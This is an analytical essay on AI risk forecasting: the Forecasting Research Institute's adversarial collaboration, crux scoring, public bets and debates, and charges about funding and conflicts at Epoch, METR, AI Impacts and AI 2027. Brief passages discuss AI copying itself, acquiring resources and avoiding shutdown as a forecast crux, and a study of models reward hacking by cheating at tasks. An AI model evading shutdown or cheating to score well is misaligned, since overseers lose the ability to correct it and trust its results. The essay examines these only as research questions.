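The tournament can't show whether anyone changed their mind after these results. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so there is no record of what a superforecaster who gave Olympiad gold a 2% chance now thinks about extinction. In Todd's comparison, superforecasters also underestimated the pace of progress. Mostly only the heads of AI companies overestimated it, and only slightly. What they said would happen in six months generally took six to 18 months.

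The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

The institute has since built panels that could record later changes of view, including LEAP (its recurring survey about AI) and a panel on whether language models make biological attacks easier. But panel members fill in surveys and do not have to argue with an opponent, so if their answers change, events will usually be a more likely cause than persuasion.

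### Eight weeks of argument

Several people thought the tournament had been a poor test of persuasion. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never heard the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion, which also had to cover a dozen other questions, was too short to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who took part, didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant, Damien Laird, reported that team discussion had dwindled.

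The institute ran a second study in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* says the institute designed it partly to find out whether these criticisms were valid, and quotes all three men. But Alexander and McCluskey published their remarks in July 2023, after the study had finished. Only Laird's came early enough to influence the design, so the institute must have expected the other objections or heard them elsewhere. Still, it repeated the study with the suspected fault removed, which critics usually ask for and rarely get.

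The institute recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters. They had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% and argued their case well. It also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, whom it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. These were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and many were recruited through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The institute wanted people in both groups who would be pleasant to argue with, so its results may not apply to less patient people.

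The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They had to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their forecasts. Moderators attended most calls. Only the sceptics had assigned reading, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. The study was therefore a better test of whether sceptics could be persuaded than of whether concerned participants could.

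An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or a world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 changed as follows:

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
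| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell, so they did not clearly move in either direction. Five of them raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and another raised one only to correct a typo. The concerned group moved down, with six people lowering their forecasts and nobody raising one.

Their reasons mostly had little to do with the sceptics. Three of the six said they moved because GPT-4 had just come out and politicians and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose. Another had moved some probability from catastrophe to AI taking over without destroying humanity, and the sixth gave no explanation. So at most three of the 11 moved because of the discussions. The study had no control group of similar people who followed the news but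 never talked to an opponent, so even those three might have moved anyway. The median of a group of 11 is the sixth-highest answer, so one or two people can move it from 25% to 20%.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the remaining gap. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and each group's account of the other's case closely matched what the other group had written. Understanding an argument well enough to summarise it evidently didn't make people give it more weight. Some people still felt misunderstood, and three of the concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group.

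Scholars in other fields report more changes of mind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. But some of those scholars had run studies together that showed when each side's theory held, and people who disagree about forecasts for 2100 can't test them that way.

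Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the study in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). The journal article refers to exploring the "limits" of adversarial collaboration, where the original report's subtitle referred to its "potential and pitfalls".

### How to score a crux

The organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would be settled by 2030. Participants spent ten minutes each on 33 of the best and about an hour each on four. For every question, they estimated how likely the answer was to be yes, and how likely they would consider an AI catastrophe if the answer turned out to be yes.

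Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, her estimate of catastrophe will rise to 28%. Her estimate if it doesn't, *q*, follows from the other three numbers:

0.20 = 0.35 × 0.28 + 0.65 × q

So *q* is 15.7%. A yes would move her up by 8 percentage points and a no would move her down by 4.3. The average size of the move is

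0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3 ≈ 5.6 points

Her expected forecast after learning the answer is still 20%, because if she expected to be more worried on average afterward, she should already be more worried now.

The institute doesn't score cruxes in percentage points, because it considers a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often more important than one from 15% to 18%. Its score, the "value of information", measures how much of a person's uncertainty the answer would remove. The uncertainty in a probability *p* is

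H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This is zero for someone who is certain and largest at 50%. Alice's score is her uncertainty now minus the uncertainty she expects to have afterwards:

H(0.20) − [0.35 × H(0.28) + 0.65 × H(0.157)]

With logarithms to base 10, this is 0.2173 − 0.2128, or 0.0045, about 2% of the uncertainty she started with. Learning in 2030 whether AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown would therefore be worth about a fiftieth as much to her as learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Alice's question would still rank among the best the concerned group found, and many questions did much worse. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's published data, a participant called Eve gave a 15% chance to a cyberattack that killed or injured at least 100 people before 2030. Her estimate of catastrophe would be 3% whether or not the attack happened,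 so the question scores zero.

Each person's own best question scored somewhat higher, with a median of 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics. A sceptic who put the risk at 1% could get a score near 9.5% from a question with a 20% chance of a yes, if a yes would raise that estimate to 3.4% and a no would lower it to 0.4%.

Even open-minded sceptics can't expect to change their estimates much, which partly explains the lack of expected convergence. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it above 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already accounts for the full 0.1%.

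A second score measures how much the answer to a question would narrow the disagreement between two people. One of the best questions on this measure was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, but would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. If METR looked for years and found nothing, the concerned group would worry less. The answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%. This is one of the few questions where both sides said the same evidence would change their views, and that evidence would come from one of the forecasting groups that outsiders criticise.

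The other high-scoring questions are less encouraging. Among those the institute expected to settle by 2030, the most informative for the median sceptic was whether superforecasters would change their minds about AI risk. For the concerned group, it was whether respected alignment researchers would. Rosenberg and colleagues reasonably think participants would take such a change as a sign of important new information. But it also means that each side expected to learn most from its own people, although an adversarial collaboration asks them to learn from the other side.

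All these scores depend on people's guesses about how they would react to something that hasn't happened. The institute hasn't yet shown that such guesses are accurate, and it can't check many of them until 2030.

### Why agreement about 2030 doesn't settle 2100

The two groups did not always expect different things from the next few years. On some questions they were close, and on others the sceptics expected more from AI. Their median answers to four of the questions were:

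| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: concerned | Chance of the event: sceptics | Risk by 2100 if it happens: concerned | Risk by 2100 if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches a milestone in coding | 65% | 70% | 25% | 0.12% |
| AI solves new mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI writes AI | 10% | 2% | 30% | 0.21% |
| METR finds AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |

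In the first row, the groups nearly agree about whether the event will happen and differ about 200-fold on what it would mean. The same pattern holds over the whole century. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The medians were 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics. Suppose an AI catastrophe requires such an AI, so that

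chance of catastrophe = chance of powerful AI × chance of catastrophe given powerful AI

With the final medians, the last term is 20/88, or about 23%, for the concerned group and 0.12/90, or about 0.13%, for the sceptics. The whole disagreement is in that term, so evidence that powerful AI is coming sooner, which is what most forecasting groups produce, does little to narrow it.

The groups disagreed partly about how hard it is to kill everyone. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. That narrows the ratio between them to about 32, but the remaining gap shows that the sceptics had reasons beyond expecting a few survivors in remote places. They also expected people to notice dangerous AI and respond in time, and doubted that AI would develop goals that led to extinction.

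The economic questions that Epoch and its critics have debated mattered less than one might expect. Whether AI would lift American growth above 4% a year on average from 2023 to 2030 had no value of information for the median person in either group. Some events could be far more informative to one group than to the other. A question about "transformative" growth by 2070 was the most informative of all for the concerned group, at 8.9% of the maximum, but scored only 0.02% for sceptics.

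The groups' forecasts were much closer over a thousand years. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant 40%, to at least one of several bad outcomes from AI. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), a newsletter from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, made this its main point after an interview with the study's co-author Ezra Karger. The agreement is looser than these figures suggest, because the list of outcomes includes a halving of the population and a fall in average well-being below four out of ten, as well as extinction. But it suggests that much of the dispute is about speed. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

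The two groups reached these dates from different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals on most continents after humans arrived. No event before 2030 is likely to show which starting point is right.

### Bets and public debates

People in public debates are usually less anonymous than the institute's participants and have more to lose by conceding. Debates also rarely produce numbers that anyone can compare with earlier ones.

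Bets at least put numbers on a disagreement. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes a bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, on ten tasks based on criteria Marcus had proposed in earlier essays. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, as judged by a panel, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

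At those odds, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if the chance of success is above 20/22, or 91%. We can therefore infer a lot about Brundage's confidence from the bet but very little about Marcus's, since Marcus could have thought AI had an 80% chance of success and still wanted the bet. In January 2025, 54 people had forecast on the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* on Metaculus, a site that pools the public's forecasts, and together they gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. If they were right, Brundage could expect to lose about $16,000. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so that forecast is of little use for judging the bet today.

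It is not obvious that a bet would change anyone's mind before it resolves, but the two men agreed in advance on what would count as being wrong. Most arguments between forecasters and their critics have not included such an agreement.

The debate over an intelligence explosion is much older than the current forecasting groups. In 2011 the trading firm Jane Street hosted a debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson on whether AI would cause such an explosion. A sponsor's notice in *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, advertised a successor to that debate in October 2026 with Kokotajlo, Erdil, Greenblatt and Sevilla.

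Patel hosted Kokotajlo and Erdil on 27 November. He had expected a debate and was surprised by how much they agreed (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produced AI better than any human expert at more than 50%. Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, put it at about 20%. Both thought that either figure was high enough to require a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if a treaty might be needed.

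Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about whether AI can keep improving AI without much more computing power or real-world data. Erdil put the chance of such runaway improvement within the next three years at 10 to 20%. They also disagreed about how well future AIs would treat people, and how reassuring it is that today's AIs mostly seem nice. For 2027, Erdil predicted AI that could beat any video game sold on Steam and robots that could fold laundry at roughly human speed, while Kokotajlo expected superintelligence.

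Erdil now expects automation much sooner than he used to. His median for AI that could do all or nearly all remote work was about 2063 in the 2023 dialogue with Kokotajlo and Cotra, and about 2045 in his April 2025 essay. That spring he also told Patel that artificial general intelligence would take another three decades. His median for full automation is now 2040. These milestones differ, but full automation is presumably at least as hard as doing remote work, so the change is unlikely to come from an easier definition.

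His view of sudden progress has changed more. In April 2025 he gave a 10% chance of a burst of very fast software progress within a decade, which is about 1% a year. His estimate of 10 to 20% over three years, for a roughly similar event, is between 3% and 7% a year.

Kokotajlo's 2023 median for the remote-jobs milestone was 2027, close to when he now expects superintelligence, so the gap between the two men narrowed almost entirely because Erdil changed his forecast. Kokotajlo's arguments may have contributed over three years of on-and-off discussion, but they can't have done so in this debate, because Erdil gave his odds in the first few minutes. AI also improved enormously in those three years, and nobody recorded which of Erdil's changes followed an argument and which followed a new model.

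### Patel's change of mind

The host had changed his own mind shortly before. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) called himself "moderately bearish in the short term". AI companies were using specially made exercises to teach their models one skill at a time, such as browsing the web or building a spreadsheet. He thought this approach would be doomed if the companies were close to an AI that could learn on the job as people do.

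On 13 November 2026, Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and expected it to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel said that over the previous three months he had debated the question with people both on and off his podcast, and had watched AI progress in fields where a computer can check the answer. Mathematics impressed him most. He recalled that a model in 2023 couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 AI won Olympiad gold, and in autumn 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours.

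Patel tried to close a gap in the argument from mathematics to AI research. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or discover new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without these abilities. He also thought they mattered less in AI research. Mathematicians want new ideas, such as topology or group theory, and care about many conjectures only because they may lead to such ideas. An AI company mainly wants a training method that works, and cares little why it works. Persistently searching and combining known ideas, which AI already does very well in mathematics, should therefore be even more useful in AI research.

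This is plausible for the parts of AI research that have a clear score, but less convincing for the rest. In the experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues that summer, AI agents did all the engineering for two research projects but abandoned good ideas after weak tests. Patel also cited figures from inside the companies, including Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Such figures measure how much the companies use AI, but don't by themselves show how much faster the research goes.

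Events seem to have changed Patel's mind more than arguments did. He had interviewed Kokotajlo and Erdil separately in 2025, so he had heard both cases at length, and he was still "bearish" that December. The main thing that changed in 2026 was the evidence, though argument probably helped him decide what it meant. In September he hosted three researchers in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). His November essay made the case for short timelines, which he had once doubted, and he thanks Thomas Larsen, a forecaster and co-author of AI 2027, for working with him on significant parts of it. It isn't possible to say how much Larsen influenced his change of mind.

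Others revised their forecasts at the same time for similar reasons. Mowshowitz collected revisions that followed METR's report on Anthropic. Cotra abandoned her time-horizon forecast in March, then re-examined her predictions in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) after a burst of AI proofs.

The institute's participants had expected mathematics to matter much less to them. In 2023, learning whether AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030 was worth 0.3% of the maximum to the median concerned participant and nothing to the median sceptic. They may still have judged themselves correctly, because Patel changed his mind about when very capable AI would arrive, while they were forecasting whether it would cause a catastrophe. A sceptic who already thought there was a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100 could accept all of Patel's new dates and still put the risk of catastrophe near 0.1%.

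Patel kept part of his old objection. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still held that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less useful at work, and that it is naive to expect GPT-6 to do all office work. But he no longer thought the missing abilities would delay the automation of AI research for long.

A debate can also change the mind of someone other than the two people having it, as it did with Patel. He had spent years asking the questions, and a host can change position more easily than a guest who is there to defend one. To find out whether his listeners changed their minds too, someone would have to poll them before and after, ideally alongside similar people who hadn't listened. The replies he chose to answer suggest that at least some did not. One reader asked whether Patel had a real job in which he used AI every day,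 because the reader did and was not seeing anything like this.

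## How have the groups answered charges about motives, funding and hype?

Some critics of the forecasting groups say little about the forecasts and instead ask who pays for the work, whom the staff are close to, and whether publishing it makes AI more dangerous. A group can respond by disclosing more, turning down money, letting someone else check its work, or arguing that the critic is wrong, but revising its model doesn't answer these charges.

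### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of new, unpublished problems. On 20 December, OpenAI unveiled o3, a model that scored just over 25% on FrontierMath. Models such as GPT-4 had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). In a new version of its paper released the same day, Epoch thanked OpenAI for supporting the benchmark. The first four versions hadn't mentioned OpenAI.

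In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong post, an Epoch contractor complained that the more than 60 mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known of OpenAI's role. The mathematicians had signed confidentiality agreements and weren't supposed to email about the problems, so most people assumed that no AI company could see them either. The Decoder repeated the claim that the mathematicians hadn't known.

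Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied in the comments that Epoch had made a mistake. He said the contract had stopped it from disclosing who was paying, and that it should have negotiated harder. Epoch AI's fuller statement, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, undercuts part of this explanation. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly, but could always have told contributors that an AI company was paying, so Epoch was largely responsible for the mathematicians not knowing. In June 2025 Epoch AI said it had told only those who explicitly asked.

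Besiroglu also wrote that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch had a "hold-out" set, unseen by OpenAI, for checking results. A reader noticed that Epoch's lead mathematician had described this set on Reddit as still in development. Epoch's statement confirmed that the set was unfinished. OpenAI owned all 300 problems in the main benchmark and had the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was still finalising. OpenAI would see the questions for those 50 but not the solutions.

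The verbal agreement didn't cover the use that worried some readers most, which was deciding how to improve a model. An AI company tries many changes on small models and can use a hard, new test to see which ones help. It can do this without training on the problems, but only if it has the test in-house. These readers thought some mathematicians had contributed in order to warn the world about dangerous AI, and had helped one company build it faster.

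Epoch changed its rules. When readers in the thread asked about its next benchmark, an employee gave only a "best guess" that it would stay private. By June, Epoch's director was making firm commitments. In addition to the promises on ownership and equal access, Epoch would tell every contributor who was paying and name the funders of every benchmark it released. He admitted that OpenAI's special access had reduced confidence in the scores of OpenAI's models. Epoch AI now lists its paid work for OpenAI, including a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data. The original deal still stands, however, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* carries a notice that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

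Equal access answers the complaint that Epoch favoured OpenAI, but it adds to the worry that good benchmarks speed up dangerous AI, because more companies can use them. Epoch takes a neutral position on that worry and will take on projects that advance AI if their main purpose is to inform the public. Besiroglu and three colleagues have since left to found Mechanize, a company that makes data for automating work. Epoch's director wrote that such departures were natural for a staff with varied beliefs.

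Epoch could test whether access inflated OpenAI's scores by comparing them on the 50 held-out problems and the other 250. On only 50 problems, a model whose true score was 25% could easily get anything from 13% to 37% by luck, so the test would detect only a large advantage. Epoch would also have to run other companies' models on both sets, in case the 50 are harder.

### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators such as METR the same access as employees. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. A few days later, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check on the company.

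Gyges's main evidence comes from METR, which had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties would have to give up the audit. Gyges estimates that METR's free use of the companies' models is worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces some of METR's money to Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former head works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. METR had about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands, and Anthropic could throw them out at any time.

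Part of the funding argument is a guess. Gyges can't prove that the $10 million METR received from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded was always meant for METR. The points about friends, staff numbers and revocable access don't depend on that guess. Gyges suggested that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public. METR doesn't appear to have done so or to have answered the essay.

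Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR's access had begun, and said evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives more of the terms. Six METR researchers got company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

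METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which moved many timelines in November, gave the company more control. Under the terms stated in the report, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it used this right to remove most of METR's most informative evidence. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It wrote that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted kept secret.

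METR's new approach to transparency, published on 14 October, was more open than its practice earlier in the year. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and companies removed some supporting details without notice to the reader. The new approach came out four weeks after Gyges's essay, but Amodei's proposal and the negotiations over access fell in the same period, so the timing doesn't show that a critic prompted the change.

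Readers can see from a list of missing evidence how much they are taking on trust, but they can't use it to check anything. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, raised this problem in a personal capacity six weeks before the November assessment, writing in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on "opaque judgment". Readers of the assessment have to rely heavily on such judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read METR as implying that it had a stronger case than it could publish. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get a report at all, and wanted Congress to demand the full version.

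METR found that Anthropic's public risk report had understated how fast AI development was accelerating, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). The finding suggests that METR judged the company independently, but it may also have helped Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public. Investors may like to hear that a company's products are improving twice as fast as a year ago.

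METR's less flattering findings are better evidence. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey it relied on was too small and poorly framed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. These findings don't rule out a subtler influence from friends. To check for that, a reviewer without METR's connections would have to read the same unredacted evidence and see whether they reached the same conclusions.

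### AI Impacts and effective altruism

AI Impacts has received funding from Effective Altruism Funds as well as Open Philanthropy. Scientific American reported that some researchers thought the effective altruism movement might have influenced how the survey asked about extinction.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts said that if the criticism was "that we are EAs" (effective altruists), it was "probably hard to head off", though she supposed she could denounce the movement. In response to the charge of bias, she pointed out that she had written what she considered one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to wipe out humanity. She also said that opinions at AI Impacts were more varied than people think, but admitted that she didn't know what all her colleagues believed.

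Writing a good case for the other side is decent evidence of an open mind, but an open-minded person can still write a leading question. The charge is also incomplete, because a motive for wanting alarming answers doesn't show that AI Impacts' questions produced them. AI Impacts' experiments with question wording are more relevant, but it wrote every version itself. It could ask a critic such as Thomas Dietterich to write a rival set of questions, then send those to a random half of the next sample and its own to the other half. If the two halves gave similar answers, it would matter much less who paid for the survey. AI Impacts has not announced plans to do this, and it doesn't appear to have changed its funders or affiliations because of the criticism.

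### Could AI 2027 bring about what it describes?

One critic of AI 2027 argued in an online discussion that most of its shaky assumptions would be worth at least a hundred billion dollars to OpenAI if they were true. AI companies therefore have a strong incentive to make these assumptions persuasive, the critic said, and well-meaning people who constantly hear the companies' pitches may stop noticing how shaky the assumptions are. On this view, a vivid story about a race to superintelligence helps the companies raise money for that race.

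The AI Futures Project had already addressed a related suspicion in a footnote to the scenario. It wrote that some people mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy, and that it was "emphatically" not doing so. But this critic hadn't accused the group of bad faith, and a story can encourage a race even if its writers don't want it to. The group has since published proposals for slowing the race down, which give readers an alternative to racing, but it hasn't presented them as a reply to this charge.

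The project could find out more by asking participants before and after its tabletop exercises whether their company or country should speed up. The answers wouldn't cover investors or website visitors, but they would be better than guesses.

Another charge is that writing about dangerous AI could help bring it about. Language models learn by imitating their training data, which includes much of the internet. If that data is full of stories about superintelligent AI killing everyone, a model that becomes very capable might behave like the AI in those stories. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* responds to people who told the authors not to publish for this reason.

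AI Futures Project accepts that the effect can happen, but thinks it needs unusual conditions, in which the stories are very prominent in the training data and developers do little afterwards to correct the model's behaviour. As evidence, it cites an experiment on reward hacking, where an AI gets a high score by cheating at its task. The model's tendency to cheat dropped steeply after every kind of later training that dealt with behaviour, but some of it remained when researchers trained the model only to format its answers correctly.

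This answers the charge better than the footnote answers the other one, because it addresses effects. But it is reassuring only if later training removes a tendency rather than just hiding it in the situations researchers test. Researchers could check this directly by training two copies of a model, one without any stories of AI takeover, giving both the same training afterwards, and comparing them in unfamiliar situations. The project has continued to publish scenarios.

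### METR's graph as a target

A forum commenter who found METR's graph very helpful also called it roughly the last benchmark they would want AI companies to optimise. The benchmark rewards AI for working alone for long periods on the sort of tasks involved in building better AI. Many people also suspect that the graph feeds the investment boom. *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a New York Times article published in The Star in April 2026, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had "fought to outdo one another's" scores, and said it was perhaps only a slight exaggeration that the graph was holding up the global stock market.

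A METR employee, replying to the commenter in a personal capacity, said that drawing attention to time horizons during a boom was bound to create some hype. But companies were already aiming for AI that improves itself, and the public didn't know this might be feasible within a few years, so the employee thought telling people what the companies believed was worth some hype. The employee also argued that if the graph's main effect were to speed up AI, companies would be asking METR how to make their models more autonomous, customers would be choosing models by time horizon, and companies' plans would set targets such as a 16-hour time horizon by the second quarter. Moore's law probably sped up chip-making in this way, the employee said, because manufacturers could plan for the next step.

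METR had also made some choices that limit competition. It doesn't publish a leaderboard or colour the graph by company, and it keeps many tasks private, though mainly to protect the test. The employee had considered publishing less often or seeking less publicity, but found neither appealing for now. Someone at an AI company added that the companies do care about long tasks, for reasons unrelated to METR.

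The reply is good because it specifies what evidence would count against it. The New York Times report provides a little of that evidence, since companies that compete over a score may well plan around it. But the article names no company that changed its training to get a longer time horizon, and boasting about a result afterward takes less effort than planning for it. Internal plans would show whether companies are planning for the score or only boasting about it. Six people at METR now have access to Anthropic's internal tools and might be able to check, although they would be investigating the influence of METR, their own employer.

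METR's record is evidence against the charge that it is motivated by hype. Its staff told the newspaper that they weren't rooting for any outcome, but that carries little weight because any group would say it. METR also ran and published the trial in which AI slowed developers down, and sceptics have quoted that trial ever since.

### Motives and mistakes

Only the charge about FrontierMath clearly led a group to change its rules. METR's fuller account of redactions may be a second case. The groups explained themselves, denied the charge or did not respond in the other cases.

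The groups responded much better to charges of specific error than to charges about motives, funding and hype. Titotal, Peter Johnson and the critic of Matthew Barnett's essay all prompted corrections. METR's staff left the 80% horizons unchanged but explained why to Jonas Moss. AI Impacts praised Adamczewski's reanalysis but left it out of the journal paper.

The difference is partly that some changes are much harder to make than others. One person can fix a bug in an afternoon, while a group that gives up its main funder may have to close. It also matters whether a critic identifies something specific that the group can correct. The complaint about FrontierMath was about money and trust, but it identified a missing acknowledgement in four versions of a paper, and its readers found that a holdout set didn't exist yet. Epoch could correct both problems. Grace could do little about being an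 effective altruist, and METR can't easily change who its staff are friends with.

Epoch has handled errors in FrontierMath differently from objections to OpenAI's access to it. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, which together made up 42% of the benchmark. Epoch didn't state in its changelog whether outsiders had found the errors. OpenAI still has the exclusive access that readers objected to in January 2025.
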